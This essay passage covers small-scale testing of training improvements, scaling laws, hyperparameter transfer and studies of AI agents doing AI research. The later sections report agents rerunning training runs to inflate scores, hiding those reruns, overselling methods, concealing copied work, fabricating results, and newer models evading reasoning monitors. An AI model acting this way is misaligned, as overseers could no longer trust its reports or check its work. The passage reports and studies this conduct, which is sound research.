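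Critics pointed out that the only compute-dependent change in the experiments was multi-query attention, which isn't meant to lower the loss. When a model writes text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and for each of its attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, which saves memory. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each, with each number stored in two bytes, the keys and values for a text of 100,000 tokens take about 260 gigabytes, more than three H100 processors can hold. Sharing them among the heads reduces this to about 4 gigabytes. In a model with 12 layers and 12 heads of 64 numbers, reading 1,000 tokens, the same change saves only about 34 megabytes. The benefit matters only at large scale, but a researcher can calculate it without training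 anything. Training runs are needed only to find out how much the sharing reduces the model's quality.

Gundlach and colleagues' later results also undercut the study's main example, the Transformer. In their tests, it already had a 7.9x lead with a few million parameters. The XLab team defines a change as compute-independent if its benefit appears at small scale and accelerates, so the Transformer, the largest advance on the team's list, should have been classified as compute-independent. A small test in 2017 would have understated the Transformer's value but would not have led researchers to reject it.

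The three largest advances in the XLab study, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, all first appeared in experiments that used around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below the largest current training runs. The critics therefore ask, like Davidson, whether small experiments combined with fitted scaling curves can predict which changes will improve large models. For that to work, a gain only has to change predictably with scale, not stay the same size.

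Three large successes are weak evidence that gains in small models usually hold in large ones. Large advances are easier to spot than small ones, so researchers probably find them earlier and at smaller scale than typical improvements. The versions in use today also include refinements that developers may have needed larger runs to find. A list of successes also leaves out ideas that looked bad in small tests and were never tested at larger scale, so nobody knows how they would have done there. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which kind of change they are testing, and to check at small scale only the kind that should work there. They noticed that every compute-dependent change they examined directly altered the attention mechanism, which suggests being careful with such changes, but they don't know why some gains depend on compute and others don't.

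### Mixture-of-experts

Neither study tested mixture-of-experts, the change whose scaling is most disputed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model such as DeepSeek-V3 have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. The XLab team didn't have the compute to build one. Gundlach and colleagues considered the method too hard to measure in small models, because it is difficult to divide the tokens evenly among the experts. They instead assumed a fixed gain of 2x, based on the literature.

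*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that this estimate is too low. It cites two papers that fitted scaling laws to newer mixture-of-experts designs with many small experts. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The second estimate is nearly three times the first at a hundredth of the compute, even though both papers find that the gain keeps rising with compute. Gundlach and colleagues also cite comparisons at matched compute in which the gain is well under 2x. Differences in how the experts are designed may explain part of the spread.

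If the gain was 7x rather than 2x at 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues' historical total rises from 3,360x to about 11,800x, and the share that depends on scale rises from 88% to about 97%. The difference also matters to anyone testing similar designs, because a researcher who measured a mixture-of-experts model at 10¹⁷ FLOP might see a small gain, or none if she handled token routing badly, and would have little reason to expect 7x.

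### Data may behave differently

Much of the improvement that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training text, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). His evidence, as Epoch AI summarizes it, is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and that they spend heavily on data. He adds that changes in method such as reinforcement learning, Muon and DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention have begun to contribute more.

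Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an example of how large gains from data can be. This small model, trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute that trained BERT itself, so imitation is more useful for making copies with little compute than for training a model that beats all earlier ones. Epoch AI also isn't sure that data explains all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude imitation and synthetic text still find very fast progress.

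*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, reports a direct test. The experiment combined seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. It trained models on these combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12x gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7x gain.

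The gains from better recipes and better data also overlap. If they multiplied, the 2025 recipe on 2025 data would have a compute gain of 44x over the 2019 recipe on 2019 data. The gain measured with both together was 1.57x a year, or about 15x, so the overlap is about as large as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The write-up concludes that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a score for the recipe to a score for the data explains 88% of the variation in results, but additive benchmark scores don't imply that compute gains multiply.

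Both numbers could look quite different in a large model. A small model has little capacity, so removing low-quality text helps it. A large model can learn from almost all the text, and strict filtering may leave it too little to train on. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which claims that filtering helps with little compute but scales negatively, so that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. This is the case in the right-hand column of the first table, where a gain in the small test becomes a loss later. OpenWebText, the oldest data set in the experiment, shows a related effect. It contains about 9 billion tokens, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP with the usual balance of model size and text uses around 6 billion. A run ten times larger would need about 18 billion and would have to repeat the whole collection. The Pile, a larger and more varied collection from 2020, did worse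 than OpenWebText in these tests, but the write-up predicts that it will eventually do better because of its size.

Recipes, on the other hand, may be worth more in large models than the 3.7x suggests. As models, contexts and clusters grow, gradients explode, memory runs out and training slows down, and much of the work on recipes goes into preventing these problems. The tests were too small for most of them to arise.

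A cruder check gives similar proportions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author says they have no experience training language models, starts from nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2's scores for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from faster code and 8x from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, and the 5x relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues. Still, the 5x is close to the 3.7x that the Patel experiment measured for recipes.

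### Small models and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, researchers can at least extrapolate a smooth loss curve to larger models. In reinforcement learning, a small model may show no gain. A model that solves 1 problem in 10 gets a useful signal from about every tenth attempt, while one that solves 1 in 10,000 gets almost none, however good the training method is. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. The ideas behind reasoning training may have come from small experiments, but developers needed larger models to find out whether they worked.

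Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, since small models improve less and stop improving sooner, but it found no study that measures how the gain changes with compute. Such a study would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows many choices about data and earlier training, any of which could change the result. Another difficulty is that its main value may be in helping models with problems unlike those in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that at any model size.

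## Testing in stages to avoid full-scale runs

A small test can mislead, but no company can train a full-size model for every idea, so laboratories test in stages. Researchers try many ideas in small runs, then test the better ones at several sizes to see whether the gain holds. Ideas that pass go into a few trial runs at a substantial fraction of full size. The company then trains one large model with all the accepted changes.

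### What the stages cost and what they lose

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, and 10 of them would improve its full-size model. It tests each of the 1,000 with 0.1% of the compute of a full run, each of the best 100 with 1%, and each of the best 10 with 10%. It then puts all the surviving ideas into one full run. A good idea has an 80% chance of passing each of the three small stages.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Compute per test, as a share of a full run | Total cost in full runs | Good ideas still in | Gain shown by a slow starter |
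|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 0.5x |
| 2 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 8 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 6.4 | 1.3x |
| Full run | the survivors, together | 100% | 1 | 5.1 | 2x |

The whole process uses as much compute as four full runs instead of 1,000, but it loses about half of the good ideas, because keeping 80% at each of three stages leaves 51%. Keeping 90% at each stage would leave 73%. Promoting more ideas would also keep more of the good ones, though sending 200 ideas to the second stage instead of 100 uses as much compute as another full run. Useless ideas are a smaller problem, because few of them pass all three tests.

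Three-quarters of the compute in this example goes to tests. Real laboratories also seem to spend more on tests than on the final model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies which found that experiments make up most of the cost of developing a model.

The 80% figure is too optimistic for scale-dependent ideas. The last column of the table shows the slow starter from the previous section, a method whose gain grows with compute. It would halve the compute needed for the full-size model, but in the first stage it needs twice as much compute as the old method, so the laboratory drops it almost every time. The opposite kind of idea, which starts with a 2x gain and ends at 0.5x, passes the first two stages and fails the third. By then it has used 11% of the compute for a full run.

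The laboratory could instead rank ideas by their trend. Adding a test of every idea at 0.01% of full size would take only a tenth of the compute of a full run, and the researcher could then extend the line through the two measured gains to full size. But extending it by three orders of magnitude magnifies the errors. If each measured gain is typically off by 10%, the predicted gain is typically off by a factor of 1.6. Among 1,000 useless changes, the top-ranked 100 would appear to give at least 1.8x at full size, compared with 1.1x if she ranked them by the larger test alone. The slow starter, with a true gain of 2x, would beat 1.8x only a little more than half the time.

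### Predicting a large run from small ones

For the more promising ideas, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual form is

L = E + F/p^f + G/d^g

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. The researcher trains models of several sizes on several amounts of text, tunes the settings for each combination, and finds the five constants that fit the results best. She then checks the formula on somewhat larger models that she left out of the fit. Training compute is about 6 × p × d, so she can calculate the best split between parameters and text for any budget, and the loss to expect. With the best split, the distance to the floor shrinks as a power of compute, with exponent

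f × g / (f + g)

If f and g are both 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the remaining distance. To compare an old method with a new one, she fits a formula for each.

Small training runs can predict some results of much larger ones. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted some aspects of the model's performance, including its final loss, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

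Other researchers have found small-scale scaling laws unreliable, and Lourie and colleagues investigated why. They fitted formulas to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the models. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The choice of how to count parameters, which much of the literature has debated, made little difference.

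Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. In a random search, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend searching thoroughly in small models and adjusting only a little in large ones. They warn that extrapolating a loss compounds small errors, so the fits are better for learning how a method behaves as models grow than for predicting an exact loss. Using this approach, they found that placing a Transformer's normalization step before each layer works better as models get larger, which agrees with current practice.

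The tuning results strengthen the warning from Gundlach and colleagues about untried LSTM settings, because their models were about the size where tuning matters most. They acknowledge that such settings could even change how the gains they measured scale with compute.

A search this thorough takes too much compute to repeat for every idea. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, a 34-million-parameter model takes about 70 times as much compute, and testing 256 settings at that size takes up to 18,000 GPU-hours. That is 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's final run, but repeating the search for 1,000 ideas would take more compute than six such runs. A laboratory can run it for its baseline and a few finalists.

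Even a good fit is too imprecise to measure small gains well. If the true exponent is 0.15 and the researcher estimates 0.14, her prediction for a run with 1,000 times the compute will be off by the equivalent of a 1.6x change in compute. Most single improvements are smaller than that.

A correct prediction of loss may also not be enough. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their design. The Tencent team's test of sigmoid attention doesn't fit this finding well, because the change barely affected the loss but lowered benchmark scores by 16 points. The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI's staff have explained that if it resembles the training text, a change that makes the model memorize better will look like one that makes it smarter. According to the excerpts in *GPT 4.5*, on Glenn Lockwood's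 website, the company's best test text is its own internal code, which it knows isn't public.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

A new method can also fail at the second stage because its settings suited only the small model. The learning rate is the most common cause. Each unit in a layer sums signals from all the units in the previous layer. AdamW changes every weight by about the same amount per step, regardless of the layer's width, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. If the layer is eight times as wide, one step changes its output about eight times as much, so the learning rate that was best in the small model may be far too high.

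*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes two main solutions. Researchers can measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a formula to it, much as they do for loss. Or they can rewrite the model so that the best learning rate stays the same at every width. The best-known way to do this is μP (maximal update parametrization), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

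To use μP, a researcher first finds the best learning rate for a narrow proxy model. If the large model is m times as wide, she then makes these changes, assuming she uses AdamW:

- She divides the learning rate of the matrices inside the network by m.
- She divides the random starting values of those matrices by √m.
- She divides the input to the final layer, which produces the predictions, by m.
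- She leaves the learning rate of the embeddings and other vector-like parameters as it was.

*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) gives an example with image models. The best learning rate for a proxy of width 128 was 0.0028, with a weight decay (a steady pull of every weight towards zero) of 0.05. For a model six times as wide, the rules give the internal matrices a learning rate of 0.00047. The study also multiplied weight decay by six, to 0.3, to keep the pull per step (the learning rate times the weight decay) constant. Models about as deep as the proxy then trained well without further search. A substantially deeper model did not learn its training data well enough, which is unsurprising because the theory covers only width.

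Training length causes a similar problem. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer runs need lower learning rates even with μP, and corrects for this by dividing the rate by the cube root of the factor by which length increases. A model that is 8 times as wide and trains for 64 times as many steps would need a rate for its internal matrices that is 8 × 4 = 32 times lower than the proxy's. A researcher who copied the proxy's rate might conclude that her new method doesn't scale.

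Experiments with language models support using μP in practice, but they don't always support the theory behind it. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that with μP, the best learning rate at width 256 was still nearly the best at width 2,048, while without it the best rate fell sharply. But the paper also cites earlier work with the Adam optimizer in which μP set the rate considerably too high. The theory assumes a very wide network and few training steps, but real runs have many steps relative to their width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay provides the stability, and μP acts mainly like a warm-up, a gradual increase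 in the learning rate at the start of a run.

Transferring settings well between model sizes also changes the conclusions about some methods. The 2025 study of matrix-preconditioned optimizers, the family that includes Muon, attributes their consistent gains across model sizes to good transfer of settings. Part of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured in Muon's advantage, from 1.4x to 1.1x, may therefore come from settings that didn't suit the larger model. Testing a really new method is harder, because nobody has yet worked out how its settings should change with model size.

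### Trial runs and the reason large runs continue

Alex Paino's remark that many innovations look good only at small scale comes from *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a conversation OpenAI published that April. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talks with three people who built GPT-4.5: Paino, who led the machine-learning side; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency.

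The GPT-4.5 team began preparing about a year before the training run started, and carried out several very large "de-risking" runs. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, they started with a familiar configuration based on GPT-4 and added new elements one at a time. They kept a change only if its gain persisted as the model grew. Another large trial run, six to nine months before the real one, tested whether the model design and the computing system worked together.

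The team still ran into surprises after the year of testing. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the conversation, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, one team member counted the differences in how parts of their work scaled among the more surprising findings. Some changes the team made during the run also helped more than expected. The staff didn't say how many ideas had looked good in small runs and failed later, so their account shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

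Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, gave a similar account to the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024. He described research as a cycle of having an idea, "proving it out at different points in scale", and working out what went wrong. He said the trend across sizes had held very well for some changes and not for others, and that some things that help in small models hurt in large ones. Researchers therefore have to guess from the trend lines and their own intuition. Douglas agreed when Patel suggested that behind every smooth curve in a published report there are many runs that went flat. He had worked mainly on making models run efficiently, with some pretraining, so he was partly describing his colleagues' work.

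Douglas also explained why a laboratory can't stop training large models and use the compute for experiments instead. Researchers who run only small tests may keep finding more efficient methods without knowing that these no longer scale. He called this the risk that something will "fall off the curve", and said that laboratories must therefore keep investing in big runs at the edge of what they expect to work. On this view, a large run also tests all the earlier predictions at once and reveals problems that appear only at that size, which then guide research for the next model.

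Some of those problems have nothing to do with the method. A fault that is rare on one processor becomes routine on tens of thousands. During the GPT-4.5 run, the team saw crashes and other errors that seemed unrelated. Engineers voted on the likely cause, and the least popular guess was right. The fault was in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up numbers, and it appeared only when the data took an unusual path through the code.

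### Why one large run can't show which change helped

Suppose a company puts five changes into its next model, each of which gave a 1.2x gain in trial runs. If the gains combine fully, the total should be 2.5x, but the finished model is only about 1.7x better than the old recipe would have been. It could be that two of the changes do nothing at this size and three work as expected, that all five work but give only 1.11x each, or that four give their full 1.2x and the fifth is harmful, at 0.82x. All three explanations predict about the same final loss, so the company can't tell from that one result which is right.

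The 1.7x is itself uncertain, because the company didn't train a model of this size with the old recipe and has to estimate from smaller runs how that model would have done. Such an estimate can easily be off by 1.6x, as the exponent example showed. The new model probably also had different data, different hardware and a few bugs, which add to the difference.

To separate the five effects at full size, the company would have to train five more models, each leaving out one change. Training them at 1% of full size would take only 5% of the cost of a full run, but the company would then learn the effects only at that size. Statisticians have had a more efficient plan since the 1940s. Twelve runs can test up to eleven changes if each run switches on a different set, so that each change is on in six runs and off in six. Every run then helps to measure every change. But the plan assumes that the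 changes don't affect one another, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapped heavily.

This uncertainty causes trouble later, when the successful bundle becomes the baseline for the next project. Any useless change stays in the recipe and complicates the code, and any harmful one wastes compute until someone removes it.

### Which improvements are cheapest to confirm

Many improvements can be confirmed with very little compute and don't need the full set of stages. The easiest to confirm are changes that make the same calculation faster, such as a better kernel (a small program that performs one operation, like multiplying two matrices, on a chip) or a faster data loader. A researcher can compare the new program's output with the old one's on many inputs and time both, without training a model. The result doesn't depend on random seeds.

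Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an automated system that uses such a test. Language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and an automatic evaluator scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up an implementation of the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, and wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. Google could test that rule in a simulator with records of past workloads before using it. The figures are Google's own, but claims of this kind are more trustworthy than claims of a small gain in validation loss.

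A 23% faster kernel cut total training time by only 1%, presumably because the kernel took up about a twentieth of that time. This would still save about 28,000 GPU-hours on a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

Checking outputs on ordinary inputs can miss rare errors, as the torch.sum fault shows. Some crashes during the GPT-4.5 run happened about once every thousand steps. On a cluster of 50,000 processors, that would be one crash for every 50 million steps run by a single processor, so a short test on one machine would almost certainly pass.

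Improvements to inference (running a finished model) come next. If the change leaves the model's answers the same, the researcher only has to measure its speed. If it saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely, she also has to check that the answers haven't become worse. With the paired design described earlier, detecting a loss of one percentage point takes about 7,850 questions. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 16 million tokens for both versions, compared with trillions in a large pretraining run. She can also test the exact model that the company will release, so she doesn't have to extrapolate.

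Post-training is in the middle. A researcher can start every test from the same pretrained model and skip pretraining, the most expensive phase, but she has to judge the result on noisy benchmarks, and a small model may show no gain. Post-training also gets expensive quickly as models grow. Epoch AI argues that post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too much time or experiment compute in 2025. The company instead scaled up post-training for GPT-5, which it trained with less total compute than GPT-4.5.

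Changes to the pretraining architecture or optimizer need the whole series of stages, because each test trains a model from scratch and the gain may depend on scale. Only the large run can give final confirmation, and there the change's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Checking a small gain from better settings takes less compute than checking a new design, because researchers already have rules for carrying those settings to larger models.

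The most expensive kind of improvement to test is probably one in long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from tasks that take it hours or days. It has the problems of post-training and also gives little feedback. If each attempt takes eight hours and the training method needs 100 rounds of attempts, each building on the last, one test takes 33 days however many processors the laboratory has. Judging the trained model is also slow and expensive. METR allowed its agents $10,000 per attempt on the speedrun. At that rate, sixteen attempts by each of two models, enough to detect a difference as large as the noise, could cost $320,000, not counting the cost of training a second version of either model.

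## Misleading reports and research that no score can judge

Most of the checks described so far take compute, and a laboratory with enough processors could automate many of them. Other checks take people's time. An agent may give a misleading account of how it reached a score, so someone has to read its logs. Or the research question may have no score, so an expert in the field has to judge the answer.

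### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI model can invent a training method as good as one that people invented recently. Epoch AI released the first results in October 2026. The human-invented method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI used two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave each one 3,000 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3's final run took, and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The models had no internet access and did everything themselves, from the first idea to the write-up.

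Si and colleagues' agents got most of their gain by tuning a slow program, which the strong baseline prevents. Any remaining gain can be measured as a fraction of SDPO's gain. If, hypothetically, the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of SDPO's gain.

Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it also made training significantly slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%, or 51.5 in the example. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, despite the claim in its write-up.

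Both models had inflated their results in the same way. When they struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, the same selection effect that inflates the best result of a long search. The transcripts show that both models had recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores but did them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up left them out.

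The write-ups also oversold the methods. They gave long explanations of mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed they had started from it. Owen and Bye found omissions in these passages but no direct falsehoods, so someone reading only the write-up would have had little reason for suspicion.

Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. They leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused, or behaving incoherently. Clearer instructions, such as a requirement to list every run, might be enough for a confused agent. But if an agent deliberately conceals what it did, the laboratory needs records that the agent can't edit and a final test that it can't touch.

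While Epoch AI was finishing the study, the companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorized its details, so their results show how well agents carry out an idea they already know, rather than how well they invent one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

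Fable 5.1 dropped a method that works, which is the opposite of reporting a false gain. An agent that gives up on a method after a few badly run experiments will miss real improvements, and nobody reading its list of successes will notice.

These early results cover a single target paper. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's models can do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Researchers at Princeton left it out of their own study for that reason.

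### Why one misleading report means checking them all

Owen and Bye argue that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using the agent. Checking a sample isn't enough, because a misleading report looks like an honest one. Suppose an agent delivers 100 reports and 20 are misleading. If the laboratory checks 20 of the 100 at random, it will catch about 4 misleading reports, and the other 16 will influence what it builds next. An agent that made as many mistakes but marked its doubtful results would be much more useful, since people would only need to check those.

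Reports that claim an improvement are the ones a laboratory most wants to use, and they are also the most likely to mislead, because an agent has little to gain by exaggerating a failure. If 20 of 100 reports are misleading, and all 20 are among the 40 that claim an improvement, then half of the claimed improvements come from misleading reports.

Automatic checks can do part of this work. Rerunning an experiment with new seeds exposes a lucky score, and removing the new mechanism shows whether it has any effect. But neither test would reveal that the method is years old, and neither would have shown that Sol's method slowed training unless somebody had decided to compare the runs by time.

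A larger study suggests that misleading reports are common even when agents know the rules. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open problems from ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics, computational chemistry and quantum computing. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up paper on every problem. The instructions set out the rules, including that every number in a paper had to trace back to a log entry. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents failed every time. So even with the best agent, someone would have to check all 15 papers to find the 4 bad ones.

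The check was strict, since one violation failed a paper. It also relied on an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the agents being tested. Inc. Russia reports that the scientists agreed with this judge's view of scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases, so the 114 is a rough figure. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) finds that, across the field, nearly all the evidence that agents' reports are unreliable comes from expert review or a single AI judge. It also finds that no known study has compared such verdicts, claim by claim, with those of people who didn't know the judge's answer.

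Newer models don't reliably report their work better. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Epoch AI relied on written reasoning to establish that Fable 5 and Sol had recognized what their reruns would do. If such reasoning becomes less informative, people will have to work out from the code and logs alone why an agent ran the same training ten times.

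### Shadow evaluations

Epoch AI could compare its agents' scores with SDPO's, but many research questions ask for an explanation, or ask whether something is possible, and a score can't show whether the answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions with a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

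Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other is about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables, such as TabPFN, has shifted from the data the model learned from. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set a compute budget large enough for a serious answer.

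For each question, Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model work for days, use tools and delegate to copies of itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

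The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, and both reviewers were confident. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

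The engineering was much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty processor environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. They were also interested in a result from the personas agent. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

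### Why the agents' papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found that most of the problems started early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on one method after 5, when a quick test gave some basic positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small data sets with artificial shifts it had created. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work.

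When a weak test finds no effect, that is little reason to give up on an idea. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 50% chance of being right, and her test detects real effects 20% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. If the test finds no effect, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 46%. If the test detected real effects 80% of the time, with the same false-positive rate, the chance would fall to 17%. If one of the TabPFN agent's six ideas was good and its tests detected real effects only 20% of the time, the agent had an 80% chance of discarding that idea.

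The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One outside review tool was more generous than the others, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the reviews listed the fatal problems next to many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

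Neither agent started again from scratch, though both had the resources to. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model use. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. The agents also lost track of instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

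To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. Sol did better in that it found a data set with a real shift. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its final candidate at a useful size. Its paper made no new contribution either.

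Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in these runs. In five cases a subordinate copy of the model invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The same model inflated its score in InnovationEval and did not disclose this. The tasks differed in many ways, and one run of each proves little, but having a target score may itself lead an agent to misreport. An agent writing a paper with no score to beat has less to fake, and the paper's weaknesses are easier to see, though they are harder to measure.

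The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had less time and compute than the original authors, and they had to deliver a paper, with no option to report failure instead. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. The team published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others can judge. Both papers scored so low that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected them too, but the study can't show how often agents fail at such questions or whether later models will.

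### What expert judgment adds to a check

In the two studies, people caught errors that a rerun would have missed. One reason is that experts have a sense of which results are plausible. Suppose 1 idea in 1,000 really halves the compute that training needs, while 1 experiment in 100 has a bug that makes an idea look that good. Of 11 such results, about 10 come from bugs. Rerunning with new seeds won't expose the bug, because it is present in every run. A researcher who knows how rare gains of this size are will look for a bug first, whereas a search guided only by its score will build on the result, as Meta's system did when a faulty evaluation returned a perfect score.

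Agents can do some of this checking. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the paper's finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It was worse at doubting results that agreed with the paper it was already writing.

An expert also knows which experiment would settle a question, namely one where the competing explanations predict different results. The Yale students did this when they ran the old speedrun code with 30 steps removed. The personas agent claimed that its method of steering a model was better than a rival method. Late in the project, after a reviewer had demanded stronger experiments, it gave the rival method the same training budget, and its main claim no longer held. A person who had compared methods before would probably have run that test on the first day.

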